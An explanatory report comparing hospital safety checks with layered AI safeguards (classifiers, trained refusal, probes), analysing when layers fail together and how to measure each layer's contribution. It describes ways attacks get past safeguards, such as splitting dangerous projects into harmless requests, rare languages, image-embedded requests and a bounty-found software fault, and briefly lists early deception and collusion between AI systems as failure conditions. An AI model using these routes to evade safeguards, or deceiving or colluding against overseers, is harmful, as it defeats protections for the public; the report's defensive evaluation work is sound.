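A second check can work very well when the checker has evidence that does not depend on the person being checked, and has the power to stop the procedure. Reason describes a heart operation on a newborn in which the surgeon forgot to remove a swab from around the heart. The scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, had counted the swabs and repeatedly told the team that one was missing, but the surgeon ignored her. After ten minutes, she refused to pass him any more instruments until he looked for it. He found it pressing on a coronary artery.

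### Ignored alerts and workarounds

Prescribing software alerts doctors to possible problems such as allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, but someone still has to act on the alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. When most alerts are unimportant, people start dismissing them without reading them properly, which researchers call alert fatigue.

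Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts and found that doctors overrode 52.6%. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. False alarms waste time and make people less likely to respond to real alarms later.

Barcode scanning has a similar problem. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the computer checks that they match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel and colleagues identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause, including damaged wristbands, unreadable packages and failing batteries. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes away from the patients, for example on a cart or a doorframe. Scanning a copy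 showed that the drug matched the barcode, but not that the nurse was with the right patient. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded.

Scanning can still prevent many errors. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed about 14,000 doses at one hospital as it introduced barcode scanning. Errors other than wrong timing affected 11.5% of doses on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it. A scanner reads the package and the wristband directly, unlike a second nurse who has been primed to expect a particular answer. Staff lose much of that advantage when they scan copied barcodes instead.

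### What critics say about the Swiss cheese model

People who use Reason's Swiss cheese diagram often disagree about what it means. Perneger showed the 2000 version, without its labels, to volunteers, most of whom worked in healthcare quality or policy (*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, 2005). He asked them to tick the statements that fitted it and analyzed the answers of the 85 people who said they knew the model well.

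Respondents to Perneger's survey on the Swiss cheese model judged an average of 15.3 of 23 statements correctly, while guessing would have given 11.5. This score overstates their understanding, because an unticked wrong statement counted as a correct answer. Of the 11 statements that did fit the model, they ticked only 5.3 on average. Just 31% recognized that an active error is one of the holes. When asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole, but only 32% chose adding a slice. The sample was small and self-selected, and Perneger himself decided which answers were correct.

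Other critics object that the model doesn't specify what the holes are in a real workplace or how managers' decisions produce them, so investigators have to fill in those details themselves. Reason himself called the terms of an early version "unacceptably vague" in 1990. He also said the idea would be of little use if investigators could find latent failures only after an accident. To succeed, it needed general indicators that could be measured beforehand and that predicted accidents across many systems.

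Reason later gave up some of this ambition. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him replying that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. They defend it as a picture that helps engineers, managers and front-line staff discuss the same problem. That is a reasonable defense of a teaching aid, but nobody can use the picture to estimate how much protection an extra slice would provide.

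Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software and system safety, has a more serious objection. She argues that the model assumes the barriers are independent and that chance plays a part in lining up the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that she misreads other parts of the diagram and that the model does consider the whole system, including senior managers, but they don't answer her point about independence. They also suggest that some criticism is commercially motivated, since Reason and his rivals have all sold safety advice.

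Reason's other work better explains why holes line up. In 1998 he argued that culture is a common cause of holes in several slices, and a 1993 version of his diagram includes a direct path from management decisions to weakened barriers. Perneger points out that the simplified 2000 diagram leaves out such paths. Someone who knows only that diagram could easily conclude that holes line up by luck.

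Critics also point out that a new barrier can create new dangers. Reason recognized in 1990 that elaborate defenses make a system "opaque" to the people running it. Wong and Pawlicki explain how this can reduce safety. When a backup catches an error, staff rarely notice that the first barrier has failed, so they have no reason to repair it. When short of time, they may rely on the backup more. If both fail, the organization may add a third barrier, which makes the system more complex and can encourage people to take more risks.

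Some researchers would rather study how people keep such systems working. *Patient safety in dentistry* (Bailey and Dungarwalla, 2025) describes an approach called Safety II, which examines why most treatment goes well, including how staff adapt when conditions change. The scrub nurse's refusal is a good example, because it was not part of any routine procedure. But studying successes does not remove the need for barriers. No one improvised a rescue in Nottingham, where the people best placed to do so did not know that anything was wrong.

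### Hospital checks and software layers

Some of these problems are less likely in software. A classifier scores every exchange it receives, however busy the service is, and an attacker cannot pressure it to skip a check the way a surgeon might pressure a nurse. Users usually cannot override a false alarm. Alert fatigue could still affect the staff who review flagged conversations, and could lead a company to loosen a classifier that annoys too many customers.

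Backups can hide weak layers in software, as they can in hospitals. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's trained refusal by turning off the classifiers that hid it. A hospital can't safely remove a safeguard from real patients to see whether the others work, but an AI developer can turn off a layer in a test at little risk. The developer can also record which attacks each layer catches in normal use, so that it can spot a decline in one layer before the other fails.

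The hospital cases also suggest asking what information each software layer uses and what weaknesses the layers share, including hidden flaws that developers build into both.

The largest difference is that nobody at Nottingham was trying to defeat the safeguards. The holes lined up through shared habits, inexperience and bad luck, and the staff would have stopped if they had understood what was happening. An attacker looks for holes that line up and can try again after each failure. A hospital can learn something about its risk from how rarely accidents happen in ordinary work, but an AI company learns much less from ordinary traffic because most users never try to get past the safeguards.

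Holes in software safety checks also tend to persist. A nurse who misses an error when tired may catch it the next morning, but a classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold will normally give the same text the same score every time, although the guarded model's answers can vary. An input that gets past both layers may therefore keep working for anyone who has it until the developer changes one of the layers.

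## Why would a classifier and a trained model fail together?

One attack may get past both a classifier and the model it guards, even though they have separate weights and different jobs. This can happen because the developer based both layers on one policy, built both from similar models or ran both on the same software. It can also happen because of the request itself, which may be hard for any system to interpret or may look harmless because it is one small part of a dangerous project.

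### One policy with the same gaps

Before training either layer, a developer has to decide what counts as dangerous. If both layers learn from the same document and it omits a type of harm, neither learns to stop it. Sharma and colleagues point out that the training data they generate from one such document, a constitution, can also train other safeguards, such as linear probes. Anthropic's later probe learned from the scores of an existing classifier, so it could inherit that classifier's mistakes as well as any gaps in the constitution.

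Testing may not reveal these gaps. If the testers define harm using the same policy, they will count as harmless any dangerous answer that the policy overlooks, and the measured joint miss rate will leave it out.

However, Anthropic's classifier constitution is a different document from the principles it has used to train the model. A model that has learned to reason about a policy may also apply the purpose of that policy to cases the policy's writers missed, as OpenAI reports for deliberative alignment. A gap in the classifier's rules would then affect only the classifier. How much protection this gives depends on whether the writers of the two documents overlook different things, which nobody outside the companies can check.

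### Similar models and similar training text

Developers often make classifiers out of language models similar to the ones the classifiers guard. Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers for its first public test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a later set from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models with similar pretraining might misread the same text. Research on exam questions shows that even models from different companies share many mistakes.

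*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company.

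Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. An output classifier could make a similar mistake if it shared the guarded model's misunderstanding of what is dangerous.

Agreement on a particular wrong option is not quite the right measure for safeguards, because a safeguard can miss an attack in only one way. What matters is whether both layers miss the same attacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions without probabilities, it reduces to

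$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two models' accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match in this sense on 82% of items. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

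Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions than on the others, so question difficulty didn't explain the trend.

Fine-tuning may explain part of it, since the trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 without this tuning and 0.17 with it. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar instruction data. This matters for safeguards because refusal training happens at the same stage. Goel and colleagues also cite research on unlearning, which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The developers of unlearning proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but it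 turned out to work in much the same way.

To find out whether a visible difference between models predicts different mistakes, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers compress together. The distance between two answers is

$$d = \frac{L_{\text{joined}} - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}}}$$

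where $L_{\text{joined}}$ is the compressed length of one answer followed by the other, and $L_{\text{short}}$ and $L_{\text{long}}$ are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths. If each answer compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,400, the distance is 0.4. If they have no patterns in common, the pair takes about 2,000 bytes and the distance is about 1. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same answers with their bytes shuffled. This left differences in how the models organize text.

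The researchers calculated this score for 38 models from answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that organized text more differently shared fewer wrong answers, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on every benchmark but modest, explaining only about 5% of the variation. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Once the researchers accounted for this score, differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes.

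Building the classifier from another company's model barely helps, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, using 15 open models with up to 405 billion weights, and read the judgments from the models' activations with probes. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted the same false claim at similar rates, 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

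The joint miss rate depends on both the models' separate error rates and the correlation between their errors. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the separate error rates accounted for the rest. Reducing the correlation by 0.1 therefore lowered the joint error rate by only about one percentage point, while that rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair. Choosing a more accurate checker usually matters more than choosing one from another model family. Activation probes also reduced joint errors, from 13.3% with the models' written answers to 9.1%, because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated.

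*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, also found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. Similar training text could explain the shared errors, but so could the way the questions were written. Mistakes in the answer key explained little. All of these studies gave both models the same job, and none tested refusal. They show that shared mistakes are common among language models, but not how often a classifier and the model it guards share them.

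### Requests that are hard for any reader

Some text is difficult for almost every model because the training data contains little like it. The open models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused only about half as many harmful requests in the rarest languages as in common ones. A classifier may have the same weakness. Anthropic translates some of its classifiers' training examples into other languages, but this helps less with languages the translating model handles poorly.

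Models can also share gaps in their knowledge of obscure subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test in which four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four answered 172 of the questions (5.7%) incorrectly. If their errors had been independent and equally frequent, each model would have needed an error rate of about 49%, close to guessing, to produce that many shared errors.

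But a missed request is useful to an attacker only if the guarded model understands it well enough to help. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, models performed near chance in Amharic, so they would probably be of little use to someone asking for technical instructions in that language. The danger is greatest for languages that the model understands well but that safety training hardly covers. Better models will probably be able to help in more languages, so safety training has to cover those languages too.

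The shared difficulty may also be easier to fix than it looks. Aziz and colleagues found that the harm signal is often still present in a model's activations even when refusal fails, so a probe with a threshold suited to the language could catch some of the requests that the model fails to refuse.

### A dangerous project in harmless pieces

A person may need help with many steps of a dangerous project, and some of those steps may be ordinary chemistry or programming. If every request and answer is harmless by itself, the model is right to help and the classifier is right to let the answer through. Better training on single exchanges would not prevent this failure, because both layers lack the same information about what the person intends to do with all the answers together.

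The only obstacle in this case is false refusals. If the two layers together wrongly stop 1.5% of harmless requests, independently each time, a project of 20 harmless-looking requests would get through without a block about 74% of the time. The person could also rephrase any request that the system stopped. Adding a third layer that also judges one exchange at a time would hardly change this.

Many attackers probably could not divide a harmful project into innocent parts and put the results back together, because doing so takes some of the knowledge they are trying to get from the model. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who lack expertise, who need detailed, correct answers to most of their questions and often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The most dangerous steps may also be impossible to disguise, because the answer has to contain the dangerous detail. Splitting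 a project is therefore a greater concern with skilled attackers and in fields where the individual steps are common professional work.

### A fault in the software around the classifier

Anthropic's first public bounty for its classifiers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company invited 405 participants and asked them to get answers to ten dangerous questions. The one report that seemed to succeed did so because of the programming error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after a classifier raised a flag.

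In Reason's terms, this fault was a latent condition, because it was in the system before any attack and had no effect until the classifier flagged an answer. Testing only the classifier's scores would not have revealed it, because the scores were right. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should have people attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

This fault weakened only one of the two layers. Refusal is in the model's weights, so a delay in stopping the text doesn't make the model more likely to comply. To weaken both layers, a fault would have to change something they both depend on, for example by dropping part of the conversation before it reaches either one. Classifiers are more likely to fail together. If several use the same mechanism to stop an answer, one fault in it can disable them all, even if they were trained differently.

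### When an update moves the threshold

An activation probe depends much more directly on the guarded model, because the activations it reads change whenever the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when the developer updates the model but not the probe or its threshold. They trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with its next public release. They did this in 18 cases, drawn from 16 updates.

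In ten cases, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. In seven cases, that share stayed within a factor of two. In the remaining case, an update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next, the probe became much more permissive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

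A common way to test a classifier would have missed all of this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It never changed by more than 0.006, because the updates moved the scores of both kinds of prompt together. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above a threshold *T* is

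$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. Suppose harmful prompts score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. The probe then catches 75% of them. If an update lowers every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays exactly the same, but the probe now catches only 37% of harmful prompts and flags 0.04% of harmless ones. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the probe flags 9% of harmless prompts.

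Training meant to improve one safety layer can disturb the other. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on a safety dataset for 100 steps and found that the probe's false alarm rate rose to 10.5 times its target at the worst-affected network layer. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.4 times the target. The probe also caught more harmful prompts in these runs, so the harm fell on legitimate users. A company might then raise the threshold to reduce complaints, which could leave the probe too permissive after the next update.

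The problem is easy to fix once the developer knows about it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set a new threshold, which brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate in the nine cases they tried. But the stored prompts need protection, because an attacker who replaced ten of them could leave the probe catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

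The experiment used open models with at most 9 billion weights, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any company's system. A company that trains and tests a new probe for every version of its model would avoid the problem. The probe became much more permissive in only one of the 18 cases, which is too few to tell how often that happens. Even then, harm would occur only if the updated model answered the requests that the probe now misses.

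### Training methods that fail under the same conditions

Developers can also combine several training methods in a model and count them as separate protections. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how far seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) might fail under the same conditions.

The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activations. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, whose results are used to train a stronger one.

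In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Developers won't accept the cost | Very high or suddenly rising capability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between AI systems | Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Safety training generalizes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
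| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

In the table, the cheap techniques that fit into current training fail under nearly the same conditions. A company that adds AI feedback to human feedback gains little protection against these conditions, because every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback. Bad generalization affects six of the seven techniques and is also one of the main explanations for jailbreaks.

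Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, not experiment, and call them exploratory. Some are uncertain even within the paper, where the text treats deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification but the table does not. Most of the conditions concern models that might act against their developers, not users who misuse models. The analysis leaves out monitoring, and therefore output classifiers. Dung and Mai regard the approaches they left out as promising additions because these differ so much from the techniques in the table.

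### A mathematical limit on filters

A classifier usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can leave the classifier unable to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, however it is trained. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds apart.

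The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of steps, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example uses two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and their product, *n*. The task is to calculate

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which means starting with a number *r* and squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

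For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The long way takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut is to divide $2^{10}$, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. Anyone can factor 77, but when the primes are very large, cryptographers believe that nobody without the factors can avoid the long way. In the proof, uncovering the harmful request requires solving such a puzzle, which the model has time to do but the filter does not.

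Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is difficult to recognize from the answer, and they acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The harm in their proof is hidden in a puzzle too long for any practical computer to solve, so the result has little bearing on a user who wants instructions they can read and follow. A classifier can read those instructions too, though it may still misclassify them.

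Neither theorem gives a miss rate for a real system. Each proves that a certain kind of model could exist, and Ball and colleagues say the model they construct for prompt filters may behave in a contrived way. They defend such results by noting that cryptographic weaknesses have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. The theorems also cover only filters that have no access to the model's internals, so they do not apply directly to activation probes.

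The prompt-filter theorem is an argument for keeping trained refusal. It describes a request that the model can interpret but the filter cannot, so only the model can detect the danger. Whether both layers fail then depends on the model's training. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgment has to be part of its intelligence and cannot be left entirely to an external filter.

### What makes the layers fail separately

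The layers have different information. A model mostly commits to refusing or complying in the first few words of its answer, before it has written any dangerous details. An output classifier can judge the answer after those details appear. If a request misleads the model about its purpose, the details are still in the finished answer, so the classifier may flag it. An exchange classifier also reads the request, which gives it more information but exposes it to text written to mislead the model.

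The classifier and the model also have different training goals. The model is trained both to help and to refuse, and attackers can use the first goal to weaken the second, as Meincke and colleagues did with persuasive wording. A classifier isn't rewarded for being helpful, so the same wording should affect it less. This difference offers less protection against unfamiliar inputs, which can defeat a classifier as easily as a model if neither was trained on anything similar.

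A business that runs one company's model behind another company's classifier also gets two policies, two sets of training data and two teams looking for mistakes. That should reduce gaps that come from a single document or piece of faulty software. The exam results suggest a smaller benefit for errors of understanding, because models from different companies made many of the same ones. Separate ownership can also create new faults. The model's owner may release an update without warning the classifier's owner, and Shire and Kim's experiment shows how much an update can change the behavior of an unmodified probe.

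## Which layer does most of the blocking?

A business that runs one company's model behind another company's classifier will want to know which of the two is stopping attacks. It could measure how many attacks each layer blocks by itself, how many more the system blocks with a given layer than without it, or what share of the system's refusals comes from each layer. These numbers are easy to confuse, and they can differ widely.

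Suppose a developer tests 100 attacks. The model alone refuses 70, an input classifier alone blocks 80, and 65 attacks are in both groups. Together, the layers stop 85.

| | Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it stops alone | 70 | 80 |
| Attacks it adds to the other layer | 5 | 15 |
| Share of refusals if the classifier acts first | 6% | 94% |
| Share of refusals if the model acts first | 82% | 18% |

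Each of the 65 attacks that either layer could stop counts toward the layer that acts first. An input classifier and an output classifier that catch the same attacks can therefore have very different shares of the refusals. To learn what would happen if it switched a layer off, the developer needs to know how many attacks only that layer stops.

### The same classifier around different models

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put Llama Guard 3 in front of two open models that accept both text and images. The guard blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, whichever model was behind it. One of the models, InternVL3-8B, refused 96 of the requests on its own, and 5% of requests got a harmful answer with or without the guard. The other, Pixtral-12B, refused only 14, and the guard cut the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 9%. The guard's blocking rate was the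 same in both systems and its share of the refusals was similar, at 84% and 89%, so neither measure shows how much the guard reduced harmful answers.

Xin and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025, with ten types of attack, seven models and six filters. They merged existing test sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows their results for Llama Guard against one automated attack that needs only ordinary access to the model. The last column, added for this report, gives the range of attack success that is possible with the filter on, given the other figures.

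| Guarded model | Attack success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Attempts that passed both checks | Possible attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3–9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 62% | 31% | 29% | 0–29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% | 0–16% |

When Llama Guard protected the better-trained Llama model, 27% of attempts passed both checks, compared with 9% for Mistral. These figures include attempts that the model itself refused, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the filter did worse. Llama Guard may have flagged fewer prompts because, as Xin and colleagues suggest, attacks that succeed against well-trained models are also harder for filters to spot. A simpler explanation for the drop in flagged answers is that most attempts on the Llama model failed and left no harmful answer to flag.

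For Mistral, the filter lowered attack success by at least 85 percentage points. For the Llama model, the filter could have lowered it by at most 16 points, because only 16% of attempts succeeded without it. These figures don't show which complete system was safer.

Nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one of the six filters. The two strictest, Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's o3 (a general reasoning model used as a filter), let through less than 5% of attempts in most cases. But a provider has to choose its filter before it knows which one will work on a given attack.

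Precision remained a problem. On prompts with no jailbreak, Prompt Guard flagged every request, harmful or harmless. The o3 filter flagged 99% of harmful prompts and 14% of harmless ones, and took about seven seconds per conversation. Llama Guard had the best balance, flagging 96% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Many of the false alarms came from sensitive words in harmless contexts, such as questions about the history of bombs.

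A false alarm rate of 6% would be far too high for a general chat service. In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, 100 of them dangerous, Llama Guard would catch 96 of the dangerous ones and block about 60,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless prompts in the test covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

The results probably overstate the filters' effectiveness in another way. The attacks were designed to defeat models, and nobody adapted them to the filters. Most of the models are also old, and the newest was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

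### What the classifier is given to read

Zhang and colleagues' main result is the share of refusals that came from the classifier. They put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of the same two models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. When WildGuard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message without querying the model, so the researchers could count WildGuard's blocks exactly. They used another model to identify refusals by the guarded model.

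| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard's share of the blocking was 0% when the request arrived as an image, because WildGuard has no image input and received only a standard line of text instead of the request. It also passed all 200 harmless requests that arrived as images. InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests by itself, so a reader who saw only the total might not notice that the guard had blocked nothing. The guard's lack of effect was easier to see with Pixtral, where attack success was 59% with WildGuard and 60% with no guard.

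A guard that could read images reduced the success rate of attacks on Pixtral to 2%. In a separate test with harmless requests in images, it blocked 11% of ordinary requests and 81% of requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

The guard's share was 41–45% when it received disguised requests exactly as the attacker sent them, as in real use. It lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points in these tests, and its share was again a poor guide to how much it helped. The test with the highest share, 45%, had the smallest reduction, which was not statistically significant, and the test with the largest reduction had a share of 41%.

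The guard's share reached 99% only when the evaluators gave it the original request from the test set, while the model still received the disguised version. Attack success then fell to 1%, and the guard appeared to reduce it by 38 to 59 percentage points. A deployed guard cannot get this result, because the attacker sends only the disguised request, and a disguise works only if the provider cannot reliably recover the original from it.

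An evaluator could make this mistake without noticing. Test software often stores the original request next to the disguised one, and the code that Zhang and colleagues started from had a single prompt field for both purposes. They examined the code of four other test programs and found similar risks in some, but they found no published result inflated by the mistake.

The error affects other kinds of defense too. In one called ECSO, the model judges its own answer and writes a new one if it finds the answer harmful. ECSO's largest apparent benefit was 63 percentage points when it could read the plain request, and 3 points, which was not significant, when it could not. The plain request helped at the step where the model writes the replacement, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would mainly help the model judge its answer. At that step, the model was responding to an openly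 harmful request, which is much easier to refuse than the attack the test was supposed to measure.

The split between guard and model was nearly the same when the researchers collected all the data again. But they tested small open models and input guards against attackers who did not adapt, so the 41–45% figure is not an estimate for commercial systems.

### Anthropic's 2025 evaluation

To test its first Constitutional Classifiers automatically, Anthropic put classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons, using techniques kept out of the classifiers' training data. They discarded any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer addressed the question and covered at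 least a quarter of the topics in a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

The model alone stopped 14% of the attempts and the full system stopped over 95%, so the classifiers added about 82 percentage points. How much trained refusal added to the classifiers is unknown, but the figures limit the range. If the classifiers would also have caught everything the model refused, trained refusal added nothing. If they would have missed all of it, removing trained refusal would have raised attack success from 4.4% to about 18%.

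The test was probably harder for the model than for the classifiers, because many of the techniques came from published research on getting past trained refusal. Some attempts, however, were designed to defeat systems with classifiers. The 14% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model declined ordinary dangerous requests.

An output classifier may also stop an answer too late to prevent harm. In a sample of 10,000 answers to such attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful text.

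Sharma and colleagues measured false refusals separately for each layer. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the model declined 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers nearly doubled the refusals in these conversations, while the share of attacks the system stopped rose almost sevenfold.

### Do the classifiers determine how strong the whole system is?

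A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited this research as showing that a system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its classifiers. They relied on this claim to compare two sets of classifiers that protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

The most likely basis is an experiment in which Sharma and colleagues added safeguards one at a time. They tested each setup on a tenth of the prompts that human testers had sent to the earlier, stricter prototype. The helpful-only model gave detailed harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because the testers had often changed the question to get past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14%, an input classifier to 2% and an output classifier to 0.5%.

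The size of each reduction depends on the order in which the researchers added the layers. The output classifier lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, less than refusal training did, but only 2% of the prompts were still succeeding by then, and it stopped three-quarters of those.

The table shows attack success in both of Anthropic's tests.

| Safeguards | Human testers' prompts | Automated evaluation |
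|---|---|---|
| None | About 16% | Near 100%, by selection |
| Trained refusal only | About 14% | 86% |
| Classifiers only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Both | 0.5% | 4.4% |

On the human testers' prompts, trained refusal could have blocked between zero and about 2 percentage points more attacks than the classifiers alone. At the upper end, it would have stopped four out of every five attacks that got past the classifiers.

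Supporting Cunningham and colleagues' claim also requires an experiment that keeps the classifiers the same and changes the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues did not report one. Their results support the narrower conclusion that classifiers did most of the blocking around a model whose own refusal stopped few of these attacks. This conclusion may not hold for models with much stronger refusal, such as GPT-6 Astra. Llama Guard's results with InternVL3 show that a classifier can add little when the model already stops most attacks.

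*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026), a smaller study, has the same gap. Maiorano switched simple defenses on and off around dummy programs that imitated a chatbot. Putting Gemini 2.5 Flash behind a filter for suspicious phrases gave the same blocking rates as the filter alone, so the model's training added nothing measurable. Maiorano notes that judging the model's own contribution would require another test with the filter removed.

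### What a safety report needs to state

To show which layer worked, a developer has to run the same attacks with no safeguards, with trained refusal only, with classifiers only and with both. If $S_m$, $S_c$ and $S_{mc}$ are the attack success rates with the model's refusal only, the classifiers only and both, then

$$\text{added by the classifiers} = S_m - S_{mc}, \qquad \text{added by trained refusal} = S_c - S_{mc}$$

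Outside testers usually can't measure $S_c$, because doing so requires a version of the model without refusal training. The developer often has one. Anthropic used such a model as the baseline in both of its tests, so it could have tested the classifiers with that model as well.

The report should also give the number of refusals from each layer, which a developer can take from its own records. These counts don't measure how much harm each layer prevents, but they can reveal that a classifier has stopped working when the model's own refusals would otherwise hide the failure.

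Readers also need to know what each classifier received during the test, including whether it could process images and whether it was given the attacker's text or the original request behind it. The report should state which layer the attacks were designed to defeat and whether the attacker could adapt to the other one. If the system stops answers partway through, the report should also state whether the test counted harmful text that had already reached the user.

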